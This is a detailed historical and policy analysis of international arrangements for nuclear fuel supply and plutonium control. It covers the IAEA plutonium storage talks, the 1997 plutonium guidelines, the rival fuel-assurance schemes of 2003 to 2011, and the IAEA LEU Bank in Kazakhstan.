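The suppliers could point to Cirus, where a promise of peaceful use had not prevented India's test. A fuel contract might run for thirty years. In that time the buyer could change its government or begin a weapons programme, and a supplier that had given up the right to respond might end up helping that programme. Governments also had to answer to their parliaments, and the US Congress had shown that it would not leave export conditions to diplomats.

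Buyers could reply that they had invested in reactors relying on the original terms. Most had also joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all their material, yet suppliers now demanded vetoes that were not in the treaty. At the NPT review conference in 1980, several governments objected sharply to such unilateral conditions. Japan and Yugoslavia had faced new demands after India's test, although both were parties to the treaty.

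The buyers' case was strongest for NPT members like these, because the suppliers' main example was a country outside the treaty. INFCE's advice that suppliers fix their criteria before signing contracts was a possible compromise. It would have protected buyers from surprises under future contracts but not existing ones, and it would have left suppliers unable to respond to risks they had not foreseen.

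Neither side was under much pressure to give way. The IAEA recorded that Western industrial countries' 1980 forecasts of nuclear growth were 30% below those they had given INFCE a year earlier. Orders for new reactors also fell, and Fischer notes that in most Western countries they almost stopped after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Enrichment plants were short of customers, so most buyers could protect themselves against cut-offs by signing with more than one supplier. The committee suspended its work in 1987 without agreeing on the principles or creating an emergency network or a fuel bank.

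## The plan to store plutonium under IAEA custody, 1978 to 1982

While the suppliers and buyers of reactor fuel argued over assurances, another group of governments met in Vienna to discuss plutonium. They started from the agency's existing power under Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA Statute, which covers plutonium and other special fissionable material that a state recovers from spent fuel. The state may use this material under continuing safeguards, either for research or in reactors it specifies that exist or are under construction. The agency can require the state to deposit anything beyond those needs with it, "in order to prevent stockpiling". If the state asks for the material back, the agency must return it promptly for use on the same conditions.

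### Bhabha's objection in 1956

The sharpest dispute at the 1956 conference on the Statute was over safeguards, and it centred on plutonium. The draft that twelve governments had prepared in Washington included control over recovered plutonium. Fischer recounts that Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, objected that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board of Governors, dominate the states that received the agency's help. The American delegation considered the control essential, because without it a state could stockpile bomb material while obeying every rule.

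The French and Swiss delegations devised a compromise. The Washington draft would have let the agency authorise each use of the plutonium from its projects. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic affairs, assessed the compromise a week after the conference in a confidential memorandum, the National Security Archive's *Observations on the IAEA Conference*. Smith thought that the agency had lost only the power to reject a particular peaceful project because it disapproved of the design, and that in exchange the Statute now explicitly required states to deposit their surplus. Fischer, however, describes the deposit requirement as part of the draft and the main target of India's attack. Smith wrote much closer to the event, though as an American official he had some reason to present the result as a good bargain.

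The final wording was still strict for its time. Hardly any reactor could use plutonium in 1956, so nearly all the plutonium a state separated would have counted as surplus.

### Why the clause lay dormant

Article XII applies only to the agency's own projects and to other arrangements whose parties ask it to apply safeguards. India also secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". Smith correctly expected most nuclear trade to bypass the agency, and warned that the general acceptance of its control system might therefore "prove somewhat illusory".

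Reprocessing was also rare. According to the IAEA's 1977 article *International Plutonium Management*, only a small group of states had reprocessed spent fuel until shortly before then, and none of their plants had been under safeguards. The agency's inspectors had no right to count the plutonium at those plants, so the agency could hardly demand any surplus.

The NPT brought many more plants under inspection, but safeguards procedures still placed no limit on how much plutonium a state could separate or keep. Inspectors had to account for the material meticulously, yet a non-nuclear-weapon state could legally hold tonnes of it.

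India's nuclear test and planned sales of reprocessing plants in the mid-1970s made this gap more worrying. In 1976 the main exporters agreed that surplus plutonium needed international control, according to a summary of British diplomatic papers in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 9-14 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). They disagreed about the IAEA's role, where the stores should be and who should manage them.

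In June that year the IAEA's director general asked a small group of his staff to study the matter. In 1977 they tentatively concluded that it might be time to use Article XII.A.5. They expected the surplus of separated plutonium to grow for the rest of the century, with most production and demand in Western Europe until at least the end of the 1980s. They wanted one system for all states to regulate the release of plutonium for both domestic use and export. The IAEA could have afforded a plutonium store, but the staff thought the agency was unlikely to build one from its own resources. A store for spent fuel would have cost at least ten times as much.

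### The expert group and its three texts

The director general convened an expert group on International Plutonium Storage in December 1978, while INFCE was still under way. Any IAEA member could join, and most countries with advanced nuclear programmes sent representatives, according to *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) by Turrentine, who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

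Under the basic design, a state that had reprocessed fuel would keep the plutonium it currently needed for reactors, fuel production and research, all under safeguards. It would place the rest in a store under international control. To get plutonium back, it would have to meet release rules that the members had not yet agreed on.

The group spent three years working out the details of a single scheme. In early 1982 some developing countries proposed a looser one, which became Alternative B. Three other countries responded with a scheme stricter than the original (de Montmollin 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). The group sent all three schemes to the Board in its final report without recommending any.

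Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, describes the strictest and loosest options. Under the strictest, all of a state's plutonium would be under continuous IAEA control. A state that wanted to withdraw some would submit a "statement of use" showing a legitimate peaceful purpose, which the agency could assess before releasing any plutonium. Under the loosest, states would register surplus plutonium voluntarily and get it back immediately on request.

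The disputes were about the meaning of "excess", the conditions for release and the location of the stores. To see how much each mattered, suppose a state opens a reprocessing plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium a year. Its laboratories and one existing reactor use 200 kg a year. The state also plans a breeder reactor, which is designed to make more plutonium than it consumes and will need 3,000 kg for its first load of fuel. Construction starts at the beginning of the fourth year.

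### What counts as excess

The state has 2,400 kg of unused plutonium after three years and 3,200 kg after four. How much of this it must deposit depends on which needs count under the rules.

| Needs that the state may count | Excess after three years, breeder only planned | Excess after four years, breeder under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Current use only | 2,400 kg | 3,200 kg |
| Existing reactors and those under construction, as in the Statute | 2,400 kg | 200 kg |
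| Planned reactors as well | None | 200 kg |

Under the Statute's rule, the state can keep 3,000 kg of plutonium at home once construction of the reactor begins, even though the reactor may not need fuel for years. That is 375 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. A government that wanted to keep its plutonium could start construction early and delay completion.

Counting only current use would close this loophole, but breeder programmes required a state to accumulate plutonium well before a reactor started. Under this rule, the state's entire fuel reserve would stay in IAEA custody until the fabrication plant was ready for it. If planned reactors also counted, a state could justify almost any stockpile as a future need, because it could easily announce plans for more reactors.

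### Who decides on release, and on what evidence

Suppose the rules recognise only current use, so that after seven years the state has 5,600 kg in the store. It now asks for 3,000 kg to make the breeder's first fuel, but construction is five years late.

Under the voluntary scheme, the state receives all 3,000 kg at once. Under the strict scheme, the agency can examine the statement of use and find that the reactor will not be ready. If it also finds that the fabrication plant can process only 500 kg a year, it might release the plutonium in yearly batches of that size. A third scheme would require the state to explain its purpose but give the agency no right to reject the explanation. The state would still receive all 3,000 kg, but other governments could later check whether it had told the truth.

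Berkhout identifies the agency's right to withhold plutonium as the main point of debate, which the Statute does not settle. A depositor could stress that the agency must return the material "promptly", while a supporter of strict control could reply that the agency has to do this only for a permitted use, which somebody must verify. The delegates of 1956 left this open when they removed the agency's power to approve each use.

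The case for a right to refuse withdrawals is strong if the store is meant to do more than safeguards already do. A state can turn separated plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, so a store that releases tonnes of it on demand gives other governments little extra time to respond, although an unexplained withdrawal would at least alert them. But a state that had spent billions on a breeder would need an outside body's permission to run it. Buyers of American uranium had just seen export licences held up for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, and a Board vote could be just as political.

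### Where the stores should be

If the store stands beside the state's own reprocessing plant, nobody has to transport plutonium to it, and the state can expect quick delivery. But the state's army can also seize the plutonium. In the example, the state could take all 5,600 kg, or 700 significant quantities, regardless of the release rules. International guards and seals would make the seizure obvious but could not stop it.

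A store abroad would remove that danger but create another for the owner, because the host country would in effect have a veto over withdrawals. Even after the IAEA had approved a release, the owner would need the cooperation of the host, and perhaps of countries along the route. Article IX.H also requires the agency to spread its stores geographically. Most of the world's civil reprocessing took place in Western Europe, so a strict reading would have required shipping plutonium long distances.

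Potential hosts were also reluctant. The IAEA's staff had predicted in 1977 that public acceptance would be one of the main problems. Hansard's *plutonium storage* records that in March 1982 a British minister, John Moore, told Parliament that Britain did not expect to store any plutonium except what came from reprocessing on its own territory. That exception would have covered plutonium that British plants separated for foreign customers, but the policy ruled out Britain as a general depot.

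### Why the group could not agree

The scheme would have placed the heaviest demands on the few states that had plutonium and given them little in return. A fuel bank offers its users uranium, but depositors in a plutonium store would have received only their own material back, possibly late. Their main benefit would have been the trust of other governments. Turrentine ended his summary by asking how to make storage attractive to countries that held separated plutonium, the problem the group had failed to solve in four years.

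Berkhout similarly explains why international control of spent fuel and plutonium failed in general. Other states, including European ones, thought that safeguards and national security measures were adequate, and that the extra safety would not justify a loss of sovereignty. The developing countries' Alternative B suggests that states without large stocks shared the objection. Many of these governments had criticised the suppliers' new export conditions, and a right to withhold plutonium would have further restricted programmes they might want later.

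The agency could not impose the scheme either. Article XII.A.5 did not cover most of the world's plutonium, so the owners would have had to agree to extend its coverage. The expected rush to build reprocessing plants had not happened. Large contracts in 1978 and 1979 had given the British and French plants a firm hold on the international market, and most other countries could send their fuel there. This reduced the pressure to settle the rules for new plutonium owners. A parallel IAEA group on spent fuel storage, which also reported in 1982, found no demand for international arrangements in the short term.

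### The 1997 guidelines

The subject came up again in 1992, when nine states began informal talks in Vienna: Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Japan was the chief sponsor. Its plutonium stock was growing, and it hoped that more openness would allay suspicion about its intentions. The end of the Cold War had added a second concern, because dismantling warheads would release large amounts of plutonium and HEU.

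The nine states adopted guidelines in late 1997. Each state declares its separated civil plutonium every year, along with an estimate of the plutonium in its civil spent fuel, and the IAEA publishes the declarations. Nuclear-weapon states include military plutonium once they have declared that they no longer need it for defence. Before an export, both governments must be satisfied about the intended use, the amount and the timetable. The states also agreed to avoid an undue increase in the number of storage sites.

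The United States had also proposed declarations of HEU and a timetable for reducing civil plutonium. European governments and Russia opposed the declarations because HEU was a commercial product and information about stocks was confidential. The other governments rejected the timetable because they expected their plutonium stocks to keep growing. Under the guidelines, each owner still decides how much plutonium it needs, stores it where it likes and withdraws it without asking the IAEA.

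### Surplus military material

The IAEA does monitor some material from weapons programmes. The United States offered to place under safeguards the fissile material it no longer needed for defence, and in 1994 inspectors began checking about 10 tonnes of HEU and 2 tonnes of plutonium in American government vaults. The United States chose the material and kept possession of it. A joint project with Russia and the IAEA, begun in 1996, developed ways to verify plutonium without revealing weapon designs, but it ended in 2002 and the two countries never used them.

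The legal basis for such inspections also dates from the 1956 conference. Thailand proposed that any state could request safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. Fischer writes that the more cynical delegates thought this naive, since no sensible government would ask for inspectors. The clause later became a basis for safeguards under the NPT and on former military material, while the power to demand deposits remained unused.

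### The stocks today

In 1997 Berkhout estimated the world's surplus of separated civil plutonium at about 150 tonnes and cited a projection of 250 tonnes by 2010. The declarations for the early 2020s add up to more than 350 tonnes, including former military plutonium that the United States has declared surplus. Britain held about 140 tonnes, France roughly 100, Russia about 65 and the United States about 50. Japan owned some 45 tonnes, but about four-fifths of it was in Britain and France, whose totals already include it. China's declared stock is much smaller, and its last declaration was for 2016.

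The total is more than 40,000 significant quantities. Governments separated much of it for breeder reactors that they later cancelled or never built. Britain, the largest holder, found no reactor programme that would use its plutonium and decided in January 2025 to turn it into a stable solid for burial.

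## Rival fuel-assurance schemes, 2003 to 2011

After the Committee on Assurances of Supply stopped work in 1987, governments largely ignored guaranteed fuel supply for fifteen years. Two discoveries revived their interest. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors saw centrifuges there the following February. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor of Urenco. Khan used the designs to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

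Since the 1970s the main exporters had tried to limit enrichment by restricting sales of the technology, but Khan's customers had evaded these restrictions by buying from him. Inspections could not limit the number of enrichment plants either, because the NPT does not forbid enrichment.

Governments also expected many more reactors. As Yudin reported in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, the world's 439 reactors had a capacity of 372 gigawatts in 2008. The IAEA expected between 473 and 748 gigawatts by 2030, and about 25 more countries were considering nuclear power or had decided to adopt it. Capacity had grown only to about 377 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

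### ElBaradei's proposal and the expert group

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general from 1997 to 2009, warned in *Towards a Safer World*, an October 2003 article for The Economist, that a state with a complete fuel cycle could break its commitments and probably build a weapon within months. He therefore proposed confining enrichment, reprocessing and the civilian processing of separated plutonium and HEU to plants under multinational control, with assured supplies for legitimate users. These rules would be part of a wider settlement that included nuclear disarmament and from which no government could later withdraw.

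This revived much of the 1946 plan, although groups of states would run the plants instead of a single world authority. ElBaradei soon had to scale back his proposal. In 2005 he called for a five-year moratorium on new enrichment and reprocessing plants, as Dawn reported in *UN nuclear chief pushes sea change*, but governments did not adopt one. By September 2006, in his *Statement to the Fiftieth Regular Session of the IAEA General Conference 2006*, he was proposing to proceed in phases, with guarantees of fuel first, guarantees of access to reactors second, and multinational control of enrichment, the core of the 2003 proposal, third.

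Meanwhile an expert group that he had appointed in June 2004 had examined the options. Its report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), suggested five approaches that governments could introduce gradually:

1. Strengthen the market through long-term contracts with government backing, including offers to lease fuel and take it back after use.
2. Create international supply guarantees, with the IAEA as guarantor or as administrator of a fuel bank.
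3. Convert existing national plants into multinational ones, voluntarily.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management, particularly within regions.
5. If nuclear power expanded greatly, organise the fuel cycle by region or continent, with the IAEA involved.

The first two approaches don't spread technology, but give the buyer no share in a plant. Under joint ownership, staff from several countries can watch one another, which makes diversion harder. But they may also take know-how home, and the host government could expel them and run the plant alone.

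The group doubted that most buyers needed a guarantee. For example, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies in two years. For the time being, the group also rejected a ban on national enrichment, because it would change the bargain in Article IV of the NPT. States without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a ban only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm.

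Under the voluntary arrangements the group preferred, buyers would still give up enrichment and reprocessing plants, at least for the length of the supply contract. They would also accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for undeclared activities.

### Five schemes compared

By June 2007, governments, the nuclear industry and a private foundation had produced twelve proposals for assuring fuel supplies. The IAEA's staff sorted the possible assurances into three levels. Buyers would rely first on the market, then on promises from other suppliers and their governments, and finally on a reserve. The second and third levels would cover only political interruptions, so a buyer that had failed to pay could not use them.

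| Scheme | Who holds the uranium | Who decides on release | Limit on the buyer's own enrichment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-supplier plan, 2006 | Supplier companies, perhaps with government reserves | Supplier governments, after an IAEA assessment | Buyer must not pursue it | Never set up |
| American reserve, 2005 | US government | US government | Announced for states that forgo it | About 230 tonnes of LEU since 2011 |
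| Angarsk reserve, 2007 | Russia, until a sale | IAEA director general | None | 120 tonnes of LEU since 2010 |
| British guarantee, 2006 | Supplier company | Supplier government, which promises an export licence | None | Approved in 2011, no known use |
| German plant, 2007 | A company under IAEA supervision | IAEA, using the Board's criteria | None | Never built |

### The six-supplier plan

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sent their joint plan to the IAEA on 31 May 2006, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. They adapted it from an industry proposal under which the other enrichment companies would make up the shortfall in equal shares if politics stopped one company from delivering. The governments dropped the equal shares, which would have required a complicated set of contracts.

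A buyer that had lost its supply would approach the IAEA. The agency would first rule out commercial and technical causes. It would then check that the buyer had safeguards on all its nuclear material and an Additional Protocol in force, met safety and security standards, and was not pursuing "sensitive fuel cycle activities", a term the plan did not define. If the buyer passed, the agency would help it find another supplier.

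The supplier governments promised little in return. They would "endeavor" to allow exports and commit "in principle" not to oppose one another's exports. Yudin objects that a country able to meet all the conditions could already buy enrichment on the market.

The plan also excluded supply interruptions over non-proliferation obligations, which left the hardest cases unresolved. In a dispute like the one over Krško in the 1970s, the United States could have argued that a backup supplier should not step in.

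Japan, which enriched uranium for its own reactors but was not one of the six, disliked the division between suppliers and recipients. Its *IAEA Standby Arrangements System for the Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2006) proposed an addition to the plan. IAEA members would tell the agency each year what they could supply, from raw uranium to finished fuel, and the agency would use this information to spot shortages early and match buyers with sellers. This would have revived the clearing house of the 1950s. Yudin saw a risk that inviting every member to contribute would encourage more of them to take up enrichment.

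### The American reserve

In September 2005 the US energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, announced that the United States would set aside about 17 tonnes of HEU that its weapons programme no longer needed and dilute it to LEU. The NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and their materials, expected 17.4 tonnes of HEU to yield about 290 tonnes of LEU worth some $750 million. The government used part of the LEU to pay for the dilution. The remaining 230 tonnes or so, enough for eleven yearly reloads of a large reactor, became the American Assured Fuel Supply in 2011. Eisenhower's pledge of 5,000 kg of uranium-235 would have made about half as much reactor fuel.

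Like the uranium in that pledge, the reserve has stayed under American control. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA, explained that American law required this and conceded that it would reassure some countries but perhaps not others. The usual American consent rights over transfers and use could also apply to the uranium. The reserve can therefore help a buyer cut off by a Russian or European supplier, but it offers little protection in a dispute with Washington.

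### Angarsk

Russia created two separate institutions at Angarsk, the site of a large enrichment plant in Siberia. One of them, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, is a business that sells shares. President Vladimir Putin proposed centres of this kind in January 2006, and Russia founded the first with Kazakhstan in May 2007. The centre owns no centrifuges and buys enrichment from the Angarsk plant. Its shareholders receive either enriched uranium or part of the profits, but they have no access to the technology. Russia intends to always keep at least 51% of the shares.

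Kazakhstan started with a 10% stake in the centre, and Ukraine and Armenia later bought 10% each. A stake gives a state a commercial interest but no control over deliveries. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel despite its stake.

The second institution is a reserve of 120 tonnes of LEU, enriched to 2 to 4.95%, for any eligible IAEA member. It would supply a large reactor for about six years, and the IAEA valued it at roughly $250 million. The Board approved it on 27 November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions. Russia and the agency signed their agreement on 29 March 2010, and Russia announced that the full stock was in place on 30 November, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. The agreement entered into force on 29 January 2011. The reserve was still in place in the early 2020s, and no state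 is known to have drawn on it.

Horner describes the procedure in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The buyer pays the IAEA in advance at the market price, and Russia moves the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. Ownership passes there to the IAEA and immediately on to the buyer, and the IAEA pays Russia. Russia also pays for storage and safeguards.

The director general can approve a sale without asking the Board each time. This matters because the government that cut off a buyer may well sit on the Board. Bruno Pellaud, a former IAEA deputy director general, had argued that such a member would try to stop the agency from stepping in, and that the Board should therefore write the rules and leave the staff to apply them.

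At Angarsk the Board still has some influence over individual cases. A buyer must have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, the IAEA must have found no diversion of its declared material, and the Board must not be considering a safeguards issue about it. A majority on the Board could therefore make a state ineligible by taking up such an issue, even before inspectors had settled the facts. According to *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* (Harvey 2010), the buyer does not need an Additional Protocol.

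Russia promised to guarantee the export, but it owns the uranium until the shipment reaches St Petersburg and could physically withhold it. The reserve is therefore most useful to a state that has fallen out with a Western supplier, which makes it the counterpart of the American one.

### The British guarantee

Britain proposed to protect existing contracts instead of storing uranium. In the first version, from September 2006, supplier governments would give up the right to withhold an export licence, and the IAEA would decide whether the buyer met the conditions. The final version, which was weaker, appears with a model contract in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). By then Russia, the United States and the other members of the European Union supported the scheme, and the Board had approved it in March.

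The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA would sign an agreement alongside the commercial contract, with a copy of the export licence attached. The director general would confirm that the buyer's country belonged to the NPT, had full safeguards in force and had no diversion or open safeguards issue against it. The supplier's government would then issue the licence and promise not to revoke it unless its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" required it to do so.

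This last exception is a serious weakness. The published standards include domestic legislation, and the model contract does not fix them at signature. A government could pass a stricter law, as the United States did in 1978, and then stop deliveries without breaking its promise. The guarantee would protect a buyer if an official or minister wanted to hold up a licence for reasons outside the published rules, but it would not have protected India from the law that cut off Tarapur. India would not have qualified anyway, because it was outside the NPT.

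The buyer's obligations also outlast the supplier's promise, which expires after at most three years, a short period in the life of a reactor. The buyer may not enrich the supplied uranium further, reprocess the spent fuel or pass the material to another country without the supplier's consent. If it breaks the agreement, or if the supplier's government revokes or suspends the licence, that government can demand the return of the uranium and any plutonium produced from it.

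The arrangement costs almost nothing because nobody has to buy or store uranium. The model contract is still available, but no supplier and buyer are known to have signed one.

### The German plant

Germany's plan of May 2007, unlike the other four, addressed the power of a national government to block exports. Under the plan, called the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, a country without an enrichment plant would cede to the IAEA the administration of a piece of land and certain sovereign rights over it. A group of interested states would have their companies finance and run a commercial enrichment plant there. The IAEA would license and inspect the plant and control its exports. The Board would set the criteria for customers, who would not have to belong to the founding group. The plant might also keep a reserve that only the director general could release.

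Buyers would have gained a new supplier whose exports did not depend on a national licence. The companies that supplied the centrifuges would have kept the technology secret, even from the plant's operators. But the host could still have seized the site, the danger Baruch had seen in the 1946 plan. The host also had to be politically stable, well connected by transport, in good standing under the NPT and willing to give up territory. Yudin expected such a country to be hard to find. None came forward, and existing companies could meet demand, so there was little commercial reason to build the plant.

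### The dispute over rights

Nearly all of these proposals came from states that sold enrichment or hoped to. Many of the intended customers suspected that the suppliers wanted to keep newcomers out of the business. Buyelwa Sonjica, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, warned of "another kind of cartel". Harvey records that in May 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, rejected any attempt to use the alleged "sensitivity" of peaceful nuclear work as a reason to discourage it. These states considered enrichment a right under Article IV of the NPT and feared that a voluntary offer of fuel would later be used as a reason to deny them the technology.

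The Board normally decides by consensus, so the divided vote on the Angarsk reserve showed how strong this feeling was. Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against the reserve, and India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. Four of the eight opponents (Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa) had at some point built their own enrichment plants, so they had a direct interest in the right to enrich as well as a principle to defend. Pakistan, however, was not a party to the NPT.

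Russia and other supporters replied that states could participate without renouncing any rights. The Board's resolution stated that the reserve would "in no way" affect rights under the treaty, and a state could buy from Angarsk while building centrifuges at home. The reply also holds for the German plan, which left participants free to develop their own enrichment technology. It mostly holds for the British guarantee, under which the buyer accepted limits on the supplied uranium and the material produced from it, but not on uranium from elsewhere.

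It does not fit the six-supplier plan, which was closed to states pursuing enrichment, or the American reserve as Bodman announced it. Early statements about Russia's enrichment centre limited membership to states that did not plan sensitive technology of their own, but by September 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Russia's nuclear industry, was inviting members "without any political preconditions".

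The legal reply did not remove the political suspicion. Harvey concedes that the sceptics were right about the sponsors' aim, which was to keep the number of national enrichment plants as low as possible. Because the sponsors could not obtain this limit by treaty, they hoped that assured fuel supplies would persuade states not to build their own plants.

Dividing states into suppliers and customers could also backfire. In February 2006 the United States launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, in which a few advanced states would supply fuel to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. According to Yudin, Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa then showed interest in enriching uranium, partly because they feared they would soon lose the chance to become suppliers. By September 2007 the United States had dropped that condition from the partnership's principles.

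Opposition to fuel reserves had softened by December 2010, when no Board member voted against a reserve that the IAEA itself would own. Four countries that had opposed the Angarsk reserve (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela) abstained, and a fifth, Pakistan, was absent, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The other three opponents of Angarsk had left the Board.

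## The LEU Bank in Kazakhstan, 2006 to today

The reserve that the IAEA Board approved in December 2010 began with a private offer. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, offered the agency $50 million to help it create its own LEU stock. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to NTI.

Under Article IX of its Statute, the agency cannot require members to provide uranium for a reserve, so it had waited since 1957 for governments to deposit some. With cash, it could get around this limit by buying LEU from the companies that supply power stations.

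### The donors and the vote

NTI's conditions were that member states contribute another $100 million and that the Board approve the reserve. According to Horner, NTI allowed two years for this and then extended the deadline by a year three times. The dates below come from NTI's 2017 fact sheet *IAEA LEU Bank*, and the sums from NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*.

| Donor | Date of commitment | Pledged | Paid |
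|---|---|---|---|
| NTI | September 2006 | $50 million | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $49.54 million | $49.54 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | up to €24.4 million (about $32 million) | €22.8 million |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million | $10 million |

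By the end of 2008 governments had pledged about $97 million, and Kuwait's contribution took the pledges past the target. Kazakhstan also gave $400,000, and an industry body, the World Nuclear Transport Institute, gave €10,000. The IAEA puts the total at $150 million. Nearly two-thirds of it came from public and private sources in the United States, a smaller share than in the 1950s, when the country pledged almost 99% of the fissionable material promised to the agency.

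The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions, which met NTI's second condition. The United States had lobbied hard after the divided vote on the Russian reserve at Angarsk. The proposal now stated explicitly that a state could receive uranium from the bank without giving up the right to develop its own fuel cycle. India, which had abstained on Angarsk, voted in favour and said it wanted to take part as a supplier. It could not be a customer because it does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

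### Kazakhstan as host

The IAEA's staff wanted a host that already had a plant handling LEU and was well placed for international transport, according to Harvey's *From Theory to Reality*. Kazakhstan met the first requirement better than the second. It mines more uranium than any other country, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the eastern city of Öskemen (also called Ust-Kamenogorsk), had worked with UF6 for decades. But the country is landlocked, and the nearest seaport, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail.

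Kazakhstan first offered to host the bank in 2009, and no other country had declared an interest by the time of the vote. It made a formal offer in July 2011, after the agency asked for candidates (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*). The two sides then negotiated for nearly three and a half years. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on fuel assurances until 2012, blames the length of the talks on both sides' inexperience and the agency's demands.

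The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in Astana on 27 August 2015. Its text appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). The uranium belongs to the IAEA, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it or obstruct its movement. Three arbitrators decide any dispute that the parties cannot settle themselves. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year for storage and pays for electricity, heating and local staff. It is also responsible for safety and physical protection. The IAEA pays for the uranium, the cylinders, transport and any special monitoring it wants.

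These promises cannot physically stop a host from seizing the uranium. Ninety tonnes of LEU enriched to 4.5% could be the starting material for about 150 bombs. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, however, so it would need another state's help to turn the stock into HEU.

### Article III or Article IX

The bank's legal basis is best understood as Article III of the Statute, which lists the agency's functions. The host agreement does not name an article as the basis, but its preamble refers to the agency's authority to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to arrange supplies of nuclear material for its members. Both powers are in Article III.

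Article IX fits less well, because it deals mainly with material that members offer to the agency, whereas the IAEA bought this uranium from companies with donated money. Paragraph H still applies, since it covers the protection of any material in the agency's possession, and the host agreement repeats that paragraph's list of dangers almost item by item. The bank does what the negotiators of Article IX had in mind, but they had hardly considered stocking it through donor-funded purchases.

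### Buying and moving the uranium

Before the IAEA could buy any LEU, it had to settle whether the supplier's government would keep consent rights over it. Exporting countries often attach these rights, known as "flags", to nuclear material, and they still apply when the material changes hands. Some supplier states wanted the agency to ask their permission before it released uranium from the bank. Rauf reports that the secretariat objected because a supplier with such a right could block the deliveries the bank existed to make.

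The model contract for buyers nevertheless mentions the agency's obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. A supplier could try to read this as a right of consent. According to Rauf, the secretariat decided in 2012 to interpret such conditions in line with the Statute and the Board's criteria, so that any eligible state could receive the uranium.

The agency had hoped to open the bank by the end of 2014, but the storage building opened only in August 2017. In 2018 France's Orano and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, won an open tender to supply the LEU. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* describes the purchase as the IAEA's largest single procurement up to then.

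Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, after travelling for more than four weeks by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 on 10 December, completing the stock. This uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant had enriched it (IAEA, 2019).

The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes, sometimes of LEU and sometimes of UF6. The figure must refer to the uranium alone, since sixty full cylinders hold about 92 tonnes of uranium in about 137 tonnes of UF6.

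### How a withdrawal would work

A state can apply if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant and it cannot get LEU from the market, another government or any other source. The other criteria, listed in the IAEA's *Use of LEU Stored at the Bank*, concern safeguards. The state needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities and would apply to the supplied uranium. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest yearly safeguards report that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering a safeguards issue concerning the state. The state does not need an Additional Protocol, and it may have its own enrichment plant.

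What counts as a disruption is less clear. NTI's fact sheet excludes technical and commercial causes. The IAEA's list refers to circumstances "impacting availability and/or transfer", which might also cover a fire at an enrichment plant or a war that closes a trade route. The list does not set a price above which a state counts as unable to buy elsewhere.

The director general decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed, so the Board does not vote on each sale. The state then signs a supply agreement with the IAEA that lets it use the uranium only to make fuel for the plant that has lost its supply. The state may not enrich the uranium further or send it abroad without the agency's consent, and it may reprocess the spent fuel only on terms and in facilities agreed with the agency. It also accepts the agency's safety standards and takes on liability for any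 nuclear damage once the uranium leaves the bank.

Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any national export controls, while Harvey calls them very basic standards. They resemble the terms that Chile accepted for its research reactor fuel in 2011, except that the United States also had a say in Chile's case. A state used to buying American fuel would have few objections to the bank's conditions.

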